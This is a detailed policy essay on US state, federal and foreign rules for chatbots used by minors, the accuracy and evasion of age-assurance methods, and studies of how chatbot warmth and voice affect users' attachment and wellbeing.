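California's definition of persistent memory excludes information needed to keep a child safe, but New York's rule has no such exception. If a girl drops hints of distress over several days, a chatbot in New York may have to interpret each hint without considering the others. Chatbots already often miss indirect signs of suicide risk, and this could make those signs harder to recognise. However, New York's rule would also prevent a chatbot from using what a teenager told it earlier in confidence to seem closer to them.

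In California, push notifications are off by default, a single session ends after an hour, and a child can spend no more than two hours a day on all of one company's companion chatbots. Because a general assistant can count as a companion chatbot, a child could use up the two hours doing homework with one. The limits have no explicit exception for a teenager who reaches them during a crisis, although the company would still have to refer the teenager to a crisis service.

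### Sexual content and crisis response

Adam's Law goes further than SB 243 on sexual content by requiring reasonable measures against obscene material, simulated romance and sexual deepfakes (fabricated sexual images or video of real people). New York bans outputs that contain, describe or facilitate sexually explicit conduct. The ban on claiming a personal relationship should also rule out a chatbot that plays a boyfriend without being explicit.

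If an operator in California determines that a child is in credible and imminent danger of suicide or self-harm, it must notify a parent whose account is linked, give the child a quick way to reach the 988 crisis line or an equivalent, or do both. The operator must not alert a parent if doing so risks serious harm to the child. It must tell children with linked accounts in advance that a parent may be notified, and tell them when it sends an alert. These provisions would have helped the fictional girl with an abusive father in the Youth AI Safety Institute's test, and the tester whom ChatGPT wrongly told that it would not contact parents.

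But a company can satisfy the first requirement with a helpline button, without sending an alert. It must notify a parent, if practicable, once it knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations. It must then also keep, for at least three years, any conversation that indicates serious self-harm or a risk of it. Families who sue after 2027 should have less trouble obtaining the chat logs their cases depend on.

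Neither state's list prevents a chatbot from discussing distress. California specifically allows age-appropriate information about abuse, neglect and bullying, but companies must take reasonable measures to keep a chatbot from trying to diagnose or treat a child's illness, unless it is a regulated medical device. Both laws also restrict chatbot responses that discourage a child from seeking help from professionals or other suitable adults.

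### Parental controls, audits and penalties

Parents in California will be able to change any default setting and block a child under 16 from the chatbot. The defaults cannot change unless a parent has linked an account, so a 17-year-old whose parents are absent or uninterested would keep the two-hour limit until turning 18. New York's bans have no exception for parental consent, so a parent there cannot agree to a more affectionate chatbot.

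From July 2027, Adam's Law also requires companies to assess the risks to children before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot, document how they tested for each harm and take steps to reduce the risks. They must test whether children and parents can find and use the safety controls, with the first test due by January 2028.

The first independent audit is due by January 2029. Companies must give auditors access to the necessary documents, send the attorney general a summary, and publish a shorter one. The full report remains confidential. Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt from audits until 2032. This could leave small companion apps unaudited for years, even though the companion apps in Clark's pilot study did worse than ChatGPT and Gemini.

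California's public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. A child who suffers actual harm can also sue, but emotional harm must amount to serious emotional distress. New York leaves enforcement to its attorney general, who can seek up to $25,000 per violation. Yanes (2026) reports in *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human* that the state can also seek the destruction of unlawfully collected data and of models trained on it.

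### Bills in Congress

The GUARD Act, which has not become law, would ban AI companions for minors nationwide. It would also require chatbots to tell users of every age that they are not human and have no professional credentials. Companies would face criminal penalties if their chatbots engaged in sexually explicit conduct with minors or urged them to harm themselves or commit violence. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on 30 April 2026, according to *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (Office of Senator Hawley, 2026). If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

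The House of Representatives passed a much milder measure, the KIDS Act, by 267 votes to 117 in June. The bill's chatbot provision requires that users be told they are talking to AI, according to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children's Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026). A Senate committee has advanced four competing bills, at least one of which covers chatbots, according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. Several senators called the House package "toothless".

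In mid-November, senators still hoped to pass some child-safety rules as part of the annual defence bill. The measure they had attached would let victims of online sexual exploitation sue platforms (Mollenkamp, 2026, *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*). It would not restrict how companion chatbots talk or how long minors use them.

### Rules outside the United States

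Italy acted early, using data protection law. In February 2023, its privacy regulator ordered Replika's developer, Luka, to stop processing Italian users' data, partly because nothing kept children off the app. In 2025, the regulator fined Luka €5 million for having no valid legal basis for using the data and no working age check, among other failings. The case did not limit how affectionate a chatbot can be with a minor if the company handles the minor's data lawfully.

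The European Union's AI Act comes closer to such a limit. Since February 2025, it has banned AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age and distort their behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A regulator would need evidence of likely harm to use this rule, whereas New York's attorney general could rely on the chatbot's words alone. From August 2026, the Act also requires companies to make clear to users of all ages that they are talking to AI, unless this is obvious.

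The UK's Online Safety Act of 2023 is mainly about social media and search. Its regulator, Ofcom, explained in November 2024 that the Act also covers chatbots that search the web or let users share characters. A chatbot that only talks to each user privately could fall outside the Act, and the government announced in February 2026 that it would close this gap.

Australia has focused on dangerous content. In September 2025, its eSafety Commissioner registered industry codes that apply to companion chatbots from March 2026. The codes require services to keep children away from sexually explicit conversations and from material that encourages suicide, self-harm or disordered eating. Services must check users' ages if a chatbot can produce such content.

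In December 2025, China's internet regulator proposed rules for AI that imitates human personality. Minors would need a guardian's consent to use a chatbot for emotional companionship. If a provider suspected that a user was a minor, it would have to switch the user to a special mode and offer a way to appeal. Providers would also have to show all users a reminder after two hours of continuous use, and have a human take over the conversation if a user spoke of suicide.

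### What companies require

The major companies disagree about whether to admit minors. Anthropic's terms require Claude users to be at least 18. OpenAI admits teenagers from 13 and has had its ChatGPT for Teens protections in place since August 2026. Google admits teenagers to Gemini and in 2025 began opening it to younger children through parent-managed accounts. xAI's terms have allowed minors aged 13 and over to use Grok with a parent's permission.

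Meta and Character.AI have both restricted teenagers' access to the products most obviously made for companionship. In January 2026, Meta announced that it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters while it built a new version with parental controls, but would keep its general assistant available to them. Character.AI had already ended open-ended chat for users under 18. Teenagers can still seek company from a general assistant.

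Adam's Law may encourage companies to bar minors, because those that do avoid the risk assessments, audits and time limits. A company that admits minors may have to reverse some of its default settings. For example, OpenAI's 2025 parental controls let a parent switch memory off, but under California's default for younger teenagers, memory stays off until a parent switches it on.

*Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reports that technology companies have sought wording that would exempt some of their key products from state rules. An exemption for general assistants would exclude the chatbots that most teenagers use from those rules.

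### Are the rules too vague?

Governor Kathy Hochul said New York's law would stop minors from using chatbots that pretend to be their friends. The statute bans "stating or implying" a personal relationship but does not define friendship. A chatbot that tells a girl it is her best friend clearly states such a relationship, but "I'm glad you told me" might imply one or might just be polite. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, told LaCasse in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that it is unclear where ordinary responsiveness ends and prohibited behaviour begins.

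Penalties of up to $25,000 per violation might lead a cautious company to make its chatbot cold or block minors. Groups that criticise the GUARD Act similarly complain that it is too broad, according to The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI*.

Supporters answer mainly by pointing to the harm. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* reports that Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's bill in the Assembly, argued that the state had to act to prevent deaths like Adam Raine's. That argument would support a better-worded law just as well. A stronger reply is that the attorney general can issue regulations with examples before bringing hard cases. Laws also commonly use terms such as "reasonable care" that courts clarify over time, and companies could easily work around a very precise list.

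Courts may judge vague rules more strictly if they treat chatbot output as speech. JCOTS recommends that legislators target design features instead of content. New York's law calls its 12 categories "features", but it defines nine of them by the outputs a chatbot generates, including opinions and flattery. Those nine are more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge than California's limits on notifications and session length, which apply regardless of what the chatbot writes.

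### Would teenagers lose useful support?

In a RAND study that Yanes cites, 19.2% of people aged 12 to 21 had used a chatbot for advice or help when sad, angry, nervous or stressed. Some of them may have nobody else to ask. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, in 2025, arguing that the state could not prepare young people for a world full of AI by keeping them away from it. A California Legislature analysis of the bill quotes his promise to find an approach that did not "effectively ban" the technology for minors.

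Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, argues more broadly against bans and content restrictions. She says legislators are copying ineffective social media rules, and prefers transparency, parental controls and safeguards aimed at documented harms. The CHATBOT Act, another bill in Congress, would require parental controls for teenagers. Mullin (2026), in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*, objects that the bill imposes a single approach on every household.

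Defenders of the state laws can reply that chatbots may still offer support and that the laws only restrict how they do it. New York still allows a chatbot to respond directly when a teenager brings up their feelings. California's law is aimed at encouraging reliance on the chatbot, which is different from answering a question about a breakup. Common Sense Media's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), a fact sheet supporting New York's bill, describes the bill's targets as features that simulate companionship.

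This reply is a good answer to the claim that the laws ban help, but it is less convincing for some cautious forms of help. If a chatbot detects that a teenager sounds low and gently asks whether they are safe, that could count as an unsolicited question about emotions, which New York restricts. The GUARD Act would take more away from teenagers, because it would bar them from using AI companions at all, even to rehearse a difficult conversation.

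### Can companies follow different state rules?

The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) describes the growing number of state requirements as complex and fragmented. Ambrose warns that a patchwork would complicate compliance without necessarily protecting children. For example, California requires companies to let a parent turn on a chatbot's memory, while New York bars a chatbot from recalling a minor's personal matters even if the parent wants it to. A company could comply with both rules by offering memory that stores only impersonal facts, but if it wanted to offer Californian families more, it would have to build different versions for the two states.

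While Adam's Law was still a bill, the trade group TechNet objected to its overlap with SB 243, and the American Innovators Network argued that it would burden startups disproportionately, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The final law removes much of the overlap by repealing SB 243's rules for minors. It also exempts smaller companies from the audits until 2032, but not from the risk assessments or default limits.

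A national law could replace the patchwork of state rules by overriding them, but states would then lose any protections stronger than the federal ones. The House left a provision overriding state AI laws out of the KIDS Act, and supporters say the bill sets a minimum that states can exceed. But a bipartisan group of 44 state attorneys general warned that the bill could limit their power to enforce stronger protections, PYMNTS reports. Until Congress settles the question, a company that wants one product for the whole country can apply the strictest rule on each point everywhere, including to teenagers in states that have passed no law.

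## How a service finds out a user's age, and how often it is wrong

Most of the new protections for minors work only if a chatbot company can tell which users are minors. Age assurance means any method of establishing a user's age or age range. A company can ask for a date of birth, check an identity document, estimate age from a face, predict it from how someone uses the service, receive it from the user's phone, or accept a cryptographic proof of age. Every method sometimes misclassifies a minor as an adult or an adult as a minor, and the more reliable ones often require users to provide more information.

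### Stated ages and identity documents

The simplest method is self-declaration. The user enters a date of birth, and the service calculates an age and stores it with the account. A 12-year-old can get past the check by entering an earlier birth year. Medianet (2025) reports that Australia's eSafety Commissioner examined how eight services, including YouTube, TikTok and Discord, handled children under 13 in early 2024, and found that many relied only on self-declaration when new users signed up.

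Users who misstate their age mostly claim to be older, because children gain something by doing so and adults rarely gain anything by claiming to be younger. A user who says they are 15 is therefore probably telling the truth, but one who says they are 19 may be younger. California's proposed rules on age checks treat self-declaration as insufficient, according to Eichen and Leong.

To check a document, a company or its contractor asks for a photo of a passport, driving licence or similar ID, often with a live selfie. Software reads the date of birth and compares the selfie with the photo on the ID. OpenAI uses a contractor called Persona. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, Persona deletes the ID or selfie within seven days and passes on only a date of birth or an estimated age.

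A genuine ID gives an exact age, so mistakes about users close to 18 should be rare. The method fails when someone uses a good forgery or, if the service doesn't ask for a selfie, an older sibling's ID. It also shuts out adults who have no valid ID or don't want to send one to a chatbot company.

### Estimating age from a face

For facial age estimation, the user takes a selfie or a short live video. A model trained on photos of people of known age estimates the user's age from features such as skin texture and bone structure. The service usually receives only a yes or no on whether the estimate meets its age limit. The Australian government funded a large test of these systems in 2024 and 2025, the Age Assurance Technology Trial. The trial's *Part D Age Estimation* (2025) reports that a check typically took 40 seconds or less, and that most providers deleted the image immediately or processed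 it on the user's own device.

Developers usually report accuracy as mean absolute error, the average gap between estimated and true age. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) measures this using government photographs. When NIST published results for six algorithms, one of the researchers said that performance varied widely and that all six could improve. Biometric Update's *Age estimation leaders emerge in NIST evaluation* reports that the best algorithm in a later ranking was wrong by about 2.8 years on average for photos from application forms.

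An average error of 2.8 years is impressive for a photograph but is of limited use at a cut-off, because a 17-year-old and an 18-year-old are only a year apart. The Australian trial measured how often systems let people of each age through a check meant for users aged 16 and over:

| True age | Passed as 16 or over |
|---|---|
| Under 13 | 25% |
| 13 | 38% |
| 14 | 59% |
| 15 | 73% |
| 16 | 86% |
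| 17 | 91% |
| 18 | 98% |

Everyone under 16 should have failed the age check. If the systems had guessed too high and too low equally often, fewer than half of the 15-year-olds would have passed, so the systems seem to overestimate young teenagers' ages. The results may understate the problem, because they exclude two providers that performed consistently badly at this cut-off.

The trial's written conclusions are more favourable than its tables. According to the report, systems reliably reject 11- and 12-year-olds when the limit is 13, but in its own results they let through 47% of 11-year-olds and 63% of 12-year-olds. The Free Speech Union, an Australian campaign group, has questioned the trial's independence, pointing out that some project members resigned in protest and that the trial team appointed the only peer reviewer. The organisation that ran the trial also certifies age-check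 systems commercially.

In the trial's checks for whether a user was at least 18, most systems correctly accepted at least 92% of adults when the pass mark was an estimated age of 19. This figure does not measure how many 17-year-olds also passed. The results suggest that wrongly accepting minors becomes rare only when the pass mark is about 21 or 22.

A pass mark above the legal age limit creates a buffer. A service for adults might accept anyone who looks at least 21, refuse anyone who looks under 15, and ask everyone in between for a document. NIST tests a wider buffer called Challenge 25, in which a person passes only if the software estimates that they are at least 25. The best algorithm wrongly passed about 1.7% of minors, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*. But many people in their early twenties then have to prove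 their age another way.

### Differences by sex and skin tone

Errors are larger for some groups. In the Australian trial, the average error was 2.55 years for people with the lightest skin, 2.60 for the middle group and 3.01 for people with the darkest, which is 18% larger than for the lightest. These differences were rated acceptable in the trial because no group's error was far enough from the average to break a rule of thumb from US employment law. But a larger error still means that more minors pass as adults and more adults fail the check.

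The trial also found that some systems were less accurate near the cut-offs for people who looked female, and that providers' systems passed more underage users with darker skin. It tested too few Indigenous Australians to draw a firm conclusion about them. The Guardian reanalysed the data and found lower accuracy for people with an Indigenous or south-east Asian background, according to Biometric Update's *Age assurance trial’s statement on bias called into question in data analysis*. The newest algorithms in NIST's tests have smaller gaps between groups, so these differences may shrink, but not for services that still use older algorithms.

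### Predicting age from use and conversation

A chatbot company can also estimate age without asking the user for anything. OpenAI introduced this method for ChatGPT in January 2026. The model uses the user's stated age, how long the account has existed, the times of day when it is active and how its use changes over time, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026). OpenAI has since added the general topics a user talks about to these signals. The model classifies the user as under 18 or not, and the classification can change as the account builds up a history. When it changes to under 18, ChatGPT turns on its teen protections and invites the user to verify their age.

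These signals are only loosely related to age. A teacher who writes worksheets every afternoon may look like a pupil, and a 16-year-old who asks about tax for a Saturday job may look like an adult. New accounts have little history to examine. What people write is often a better clue, but systems that use it still miss many teenagers. The language model that Namvarpour and colleagues used to find teenagers' Reddit posts was usually right about the posts it picked out, but it missed 26% of the posts labelled as teenagers' in the reference data.

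The Decoder, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI's system misclassified about 12% of minors as adults. It also gives an estimate of 100 million weekly users under 18. If that error rate held across all of them, about 12 million minors would have been given the adult version.

The Youth AI Safety Institute tested the system in autumn 2026, as Fowler (2026) describes in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*. Over a week, testers using adult accounts sent about 1,000 messages about puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework. None of the accounts switched to the teen version, even after the testers repeatedly wrote that they were 13. ChatGPT mentioned that age in a reply, so its language model had the information, but the age predictor failed to act on it.

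The test does not give an error rate, because testers used a small set of accounts for only seven days, and a system that relies on long-term patterns might have caught them later. But a week is long enough for a child to have many conversations without protection. These missed detections are also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that it defaults to the safer version when it is not confident about someone's age.

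Services also mistake adults for minors. Some adults complained that ChatGPT had put them in teen mode and that correcting the mistake invaded their privacy, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring*. Adults can appeal by sending Persona a selfie or a document, and in Italy sometimes both. OpenAI warns that verification isn't available for every account.

The appeal works less well when the system has wrongly moved a teenager to the adult version. OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18* explains that parents cannot verify a teenager's age on their behalf. A parent who notices the mistake can only ask the teenager to verify their age, and the teenager may prefer the adult version.

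Character.AI needed to check ages after it decided to end open-ended chat for under-18s in November 2025. It said it would use its own prediction model and outside services, including Persona. Megan Garcia, whose son's death led to the first lawsuit against the company, called the plan meaningless without transparency about how it would work, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025). The announcement gave no error rates. Errors matter more for Character.AI than for ChatGPT, because an adult mistaken for a minor loses Character.AI's main product but can still use ChatGPT with some limits.

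### Signals from phones and cryptographic proofs

Phones and app stores can provide a user's age range so that each app doesn't have to run its own check. Under California's Digital Age Assurance Act, the operating system collects a user's age when someone sets up an account on the device. When the user downloads and opens an app, the developer has to request an age signal, which gives one of four ranges: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or 18 and over. Eichen and Leong explain that a developer who receives the signal legally counts as knowing the user's age range. The developer can store the range with the account and never needs to see a birth date or a face.

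The signal is only as accurate as the age entered at setup. A parent is likely to enter the right age for a young child's first phone, which makes this method more reliable than a question the child answers alone. It fails when children use a parent's tablet or set up the device themselves. It also does not reliably cover chatbots opened in a web browser. For those, California's proposed rules would have companies use another method, such as facial analysis or an identity document.

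Those rules would also allow cryptographic proofs, which confirm that a person is over a certain age and disclose nothing else about them. The process has several steps:

1. An organisation that already knows the person's birth date, such as a government office, issues a digital credential and signs it with a secret key.
2. The person keeps the credential on their phone.
3. A chatbot service asks whether the user is over 18.
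4. The phone calculates a proof that it holds a validly signed credential with a birth date at least 18 years ago.
5. The service checks the proof with the issuer's public key and learns only that the answer is yes.

The service can store only that answer. In a well-designed system, the phone produces a new proof each time, so two services can't compare records to find out that they share a customer, and the issuer doesn't learn which services the person visits.

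The mathematics is very reliable, but the proof shows only that the phone holds a valid credential. A teenager who knows the passcode to a parent's phone could use the parent's credential. Adults also need a trusted issuer and a suitable phone to take part. Those without an issuer cannot use facial estimation instead, because the Australian trial concluded that its estimates are too uncertain to support a reusable credential.

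### What moving the threshold does

Facial estimation and behavioural prediction both produce a score, and a company has to choose the score at which it treats someone as a minor. Suppose a service has 1,000,000 users, of whom 15% are minors, and its system correctly flags 90% of minors and wrongly flags 5% of adults. The system would flag 135,000 of the 150,000 minors, miss the other 15,000, and wrongly flag 42,500 of the 850,000 adults. About 76% of the 177,500 people flagged would be minors.

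The company can flag more or fewer people without improving the system at all. The table assumes that the scores of minors and adults form two overlapping bell curves of equal width:

| Policy | Minors caught | Minors missed | Adults flagged | Minors among those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag only clear cases | 73% | 40,500 | 8,500 | 93% |
| Middle setting | 90% | 15,000 | 42,500 | 76% |
| Flag doubtful cases too | 97% | 4,500 | 127,500 | 53% |

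As a service loosens its standard of evidence, it wrongly flags more adults for each additional minor it protects. Moving from the strictest standard to the middle setting protects 25,500 more minors and flags 34,000 more adults, or about 1.3 adults per minor. The next step protects 10,500 more minors and flags 85,000 more adults, or about eight per minor. Only a better system or a different kind of evidence can reduce both errors at once.

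As with crisis detection, a larger share of flags are wrong when fewer users are minors. If only 3% of users were minors, the middle setting would still catch 90% of them, but just 36% of the people flagged would be minors. A company could truthfully advertise the same 90% detection rate for a homework app and an office assistant, but most complaints about the office assistant would come from adults who had been wrongly flagged.

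Appeals change the totals again, because most of the 42,500 adults could leave teen mode by taking a selfie, but so could some of the 135,000 minors. If one minor in ten tried and a fifth of those passed, 2,700 minors would return to the adult version, verified as adults. These mistakes could last on ChatGPT because OpenAI stops running age prediction on an account once its owner has verified their age.

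### How minors get past the checks

Australia has the most detailed evidence on what happens when a government requires age checks for a service that nearly every teenager wants. Since 10 December 2025, large social media platforms have had to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from holding accounts. The law does not cover chatbots as such, but the platforms use many of the same age-check methods as chatbot services.

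Many children kept their accounts, and most did not need a clever trick. eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) followed up about 1,000 parents and children three months after the law took effect. The share of 10- to 15-year-olds with an account on at least one restricted platform had fallen from 52.4% to 42.1%. The children who still had accounts gave these reasons, among others:

| Reason | Share |
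|---|---|
| The platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age | 50.2% |
| They had listed their age as 16 or over | 37.1% |
| The platform had estimated their age wrongly | 18.2% |

Fewer children reported using a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a person appear to be in another country, or getting help from a parent. eSafety suggests that they had little need to, because the platforms asked for so little proof of age. VPN use might rise if the checks became stricter, so the early figures are a poor guide to how many children would use one then.

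*Australia's under-16 social media ban stumbles at the first age check* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that testers from KJR, the company that had run the government trial, later opened 50 accounts on nine platforms with a stated age of 16. None of the platforms asked for proof of age. Companies had planned to run facial checks only on users whose behaviour suggested they were children, so these checks cannot catch a child whom the behavioural stage misses.

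eSafety's *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026) found that some platforms let under-16s repeat the same age check until they passed. If each attempt had a 20% chance of a wrong pass and the attempts were independent, about two thirds of children would pass within five tries. The real figure would be lower because the same face tends to produce similar estimates, although a child could make them vary more by changing the lighting or the angle.

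Platforms prompted users who had already said they were under 16 to take a check that could raise their recorded age, according to Clayton Utz's *Social media minimum age restrictions*. This made mistakes more likely, because a child who admits to being 14 is probably telling the truth and a face scan of a 14-year-old is often wrong. In another survey, 31% of children had taken a face scan to check their age, and close to half of those said they had passed as over 16 (AdNews' *Most under 16s remain online, despite social media ban* (2026)).

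Children can also move to another service. In eSafety's survey, the share using Pinterest, which the regulator had not listed as restricted, rose from 16.6% to 21.8%. But use of Reddit, which was on the list, also rose, so children seeking weaker rules cannot explain every change. *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far* (Holt, 2026) notes that there was no statistically significant change in the use of AI chatbots. This is mildly reassuring for anyone who feared that teenagers would replace friends on Instagram with chatbots, though three months is a short time and most teenagers had kept their accounts.

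Evidence on how people in the UK and the US respond to age checks comes mainly from pornography sites and does not separate minors from adults. VPN apps rose to the top of British download charts in July 2025, when these sites had to start checking ages. In US states with similar laws, researchers found that searches for the largest site that complied fell by about half, while searches for a major rival that did not comply rose by about half. Many of the people searching were presumably adults protecting their privacy. A strict chatbot law could have a similar effect, because anyone with a good enough computer can download an open-weight model for free and run it without an age check.

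Borrowed accounts are harder to measure. An identity check establishes who opened an account but cannot show who is using it a month later. Behavioural prediction can detect a change in how someone uses the account, but OpenAI loses this advantage when it stops predicting ages for verified users.

### Privacy, data breaches and anonymity

People tell chatbots things they would not want connected to their names, so an identity check may deter the people who most need privacy, such as a teenager questioning their sexuality or an adult planning to leave a violent partner. When OpenAI announced its identity checks, it called them a "privacy compromise for adults" but thought the trade-off worthwhile, according to 404 Media's *ChatGPT Will Guess Your Age and Might Require ID for Age Verification*.

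Stored documents can also leak. In October 2025, Discord disclosed that hackers might have obtained photos of about 70,000 users' identity documents through a customer support contractor. Some users had sent the documents to appeal a decision about their age, so the people at risk included adults whose age an automated check had got wrong.

Supporters of age checks reply that companies cannot leak data they do not store. Most providers in the Australian trial kept no facial images, and a cryptographic proof lets a chatbot company check a user's age without handling a document. The technology makes this possible, but it depends on companies choosing the private version. Biometric Update's *Private, effective age verification is possible* reports that the trial found some providers building tools to let regulators, police or coroners retrace a person's checks later, which could mean keeping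 far more data than necessary.

Behavioural prediction does not require documents, but it intrudes on privacy in another way, because the company continually analyses how and when people use the service and what they discuss. ChatGPT users who object can verify their age with Persona, if that option is open to them. This check is also intrusive, but it happens once, and OpenAI then stops the predictions.

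### The constitutional cases

In June 2025, the US Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires sites with a large share of sexual material to verify visitors' ages (*Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, decided six to three). Opponents of age-check laws argue that the checks burden adults' free speech, an argument the Court rejected for pornography. The majority reasoned that states may keep minors from material that is obscene for them, and that an age check is an ordinary way to do so that burdens adults only incidentally. The three dissenting justices agreed that the state had a strong interest in protecting children, but wanted Texas to show that no less restrictive method would work as well.

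The ruling does not settle what states may require of chatbots. Minors have no constitutional right to pornography, but they have a right to most other speech, and a general assistant mostly talks about homework, hobbies and everyday problems. When the Supreme Court let Mississippi enforce an age-check law for social media in August 2025, Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote separately that the law was probably unconstitutional. A company challenging a chatbot law could argue that its product is more like social media than a pornography site.

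States can answer that their laws, unlike a ban, let teenagers keep using chatbots, and that the age check only determines which version they get. This answer is stronger for California's default settings than for the GUARD Act's proposed ban.

None of this restricts companies that check ages voluntarily. Kathleen Farley of the industry group Chamber of Progress told Bloomberg Government that Character.AI's decision to exclude minors was the kind of choice the First Amendment encourages.

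### Treating every user of unknown age as a minor

A company can also give every user the protected version until they prove they are an adult, an approach that California's and New York's laws encourage. The company then doesn't have to identify minors, because a minor who does nothing stays protected. The errors that matter come from minors who deliberately pass as adults.

In the invented service with 1,000,000 users, suppose that 60% of the adults prove their age and the rest refuse or don't bother. Then 340,000 adults would get the protected version, compared with 42,500 under the middle setting. If 10% of the minors tried to pass as adults and a fifth of those succeeded, 3,000 would reach the adult version, compared with 15,000 under the middle setting. But if half of the minors tried and a fifth of those succeeded, 15,000 would get through, the same number as under the middle setting,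 so the quality of the check still matters, particularly for determined teenagers.

The policy also changes who has to hand over personal data. When a service predicts age, only the people it flags have a reason to verify. A protected default gives every adult who wants the full product a reason to verify, so contractors such as Persona process far more ID documents and face images. Adults can stay anonymous by accepting the limits. Critics can reply that this makes people give up privacy to get lawful speech, and a court might agree if the limits affected what the chatbot could discuss.

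Companies would have more reason to make checks quick and private, since adults who give up on a check would be dissatisfied customers. Some adults may also benefit from the protections. Meetali Jain, whose organisation represents families suing chatbot companies, argues that adults are susceptible to manipulative design too.

The effect on an adult mistaken for a minor depends on the restrictions. Someone who uses a chatbot to write reports would hardly notice a ban on romantic role-play, but a two-hour daily limit could stop them in the middle of the working day.

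## Whether changing how a chatbot talks reduces harm

Once a company establishes that a user is a minor, it can keep the chatbot available but change how it behaves, as the new laws in California and New York require. Legislators expect a plainer chatbot to seem less like a friend, so that teenagers spend less time with it, fewer become dependent on it and fewer come to serious harm. Each of these steps needs its own evidence, because making a chatbot seem less human doesn't necessarily reduce use, and reducing use doesn't necessarily improve health. Researchers have mostly studied the early steps, and mostly in adults.

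### Less emotional language

A chatbot that says it cares may make a teenager feel cared for and want to come back. Kim and colleagues found that adolescents felt closer to an affectionate chatbot than to a plain one, but their participants only read conversations. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues had 2,028 UK adults talk to a chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks (*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, 2025).

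The researchers used an openly available model, Llama-3.1-70B, and found a pattern in its internal activity that goes with relationship-seeking behaviour, such as joking, expressing emotion or claiming to have had experiences. Adding or subtracting a measured amount of this pattern, called a steering vector, makes the model warmer or colder. They made five versions, from −1 (cold and formal) through 0 (the unaltered model) to +1 (the warmest). They randomly assigned each participant to one version and to a topic, either personal matters or UK politics. The table compares the warm versions with the cold ones.

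| Rating, on a scale from 0 to 100 | Warm versions minus cold versions |
|---|---|
| More like a friend than a tool | 14.5 |
| Feeling understood and connected | 10.3 |
| Engaging | 7.4 |
| Sadness when conversations ended | 6.0 |
| Wanting AI companionship in future | 5.8 |
| Believing that AI really is conscious | 4.9 |
| Relying on the chatbot | 2.7 |
| Helpful | 0.2 (not significant) |

Warmth therefore changed how people saw the chatbot more than how much they relied on it, and it did not make the chatbot seem more helpful. It also had no detectable effect on health. Participants answered standard questionnaires about depression, anxiety, wellbeing, loneliness and social contact before and after the four weeks. The difference in emotional health between the warm and cold groups was 0.00 standard deviations, with a margin of error of 0.05. A month of warm conversation probably did the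 average adult little good or harm, although a few people could have been harmed without noticeably changing the average.

Participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold versions in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Sadness at the end of conversations grew, especially in the last week, when participants were about to lose access. About 23% of participants wanted the chatbot more over time while liking it less, which Kirk and colleagues treat as a sign of developing dependency. They estimate that one additional person showed this pattern for every 23 who got a warm version instead of a cold one. This pattern only reflects a change in someone's ratings, so it is much milder than the loss of control that some teenagers report on Reddit.

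Attachment peaked at the moderately warm setting of +0.5 and was lower at +1, where the model's displays of emotion seem to have put people off. A typical model released in 2025 was at an estimated +0.28, close to the peak. If teenagers respond in the same way, a rule that only tones down an effusive companion could make it more appealing. To reduce attachment, a company might have to make its chatbot less warm than a typical 2025 model.

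The conversation's topic affected reliance more than the chatbot's style did. People assigned to personal topics relied on the chatbot 8.6 points more than those assigned to politics, about three times the effect of warmth. They also ended the month with slightly worse emotional health, by 0.06 standard deviations. A company can change its chatbot's tone more easily than it can change what teenagers want to talk about.

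Removing warmth may also remove some comfort. Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine, describes an experiment in which a 15-minute conversation with a helpful but unemotional bot reduced loneliness slightly, and one with a friendly, empathetic bot reduced it more. But Kirk and colleagues found that warm chatbots improved mood less as the month went on. At the end of their trial, participants could choose to say goodbye to the chatbot. Of those who said goodbye to the coldest version, 15.8% felt worse afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% for the other versions.

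### A plainer voice

An expressive voice can convey affection even when the words are ordinary, so a flat voice might keep users from becoming attached. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this in a four-week trial with 981 adults who used ChatGPT (*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). The researchers came from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

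The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three modes (text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally expressive "engaging" voice) and one of three types of conversation (any topic, personal topics or impersonal topics). The nine resulting groups exchanged more than 300,000 messages with the chatbot. The researchers measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

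Neither the mode nor the type of conversation had a significant effect on any of the four outcomes. The conversations did differ between groups, so the lack of effect was not because the versions were indistinguishable. An early version of the paper suggested that voice was better than text for light users and that this advantage faded with heavy use, but the revised paper reports no significant effect of the assigned conditions.

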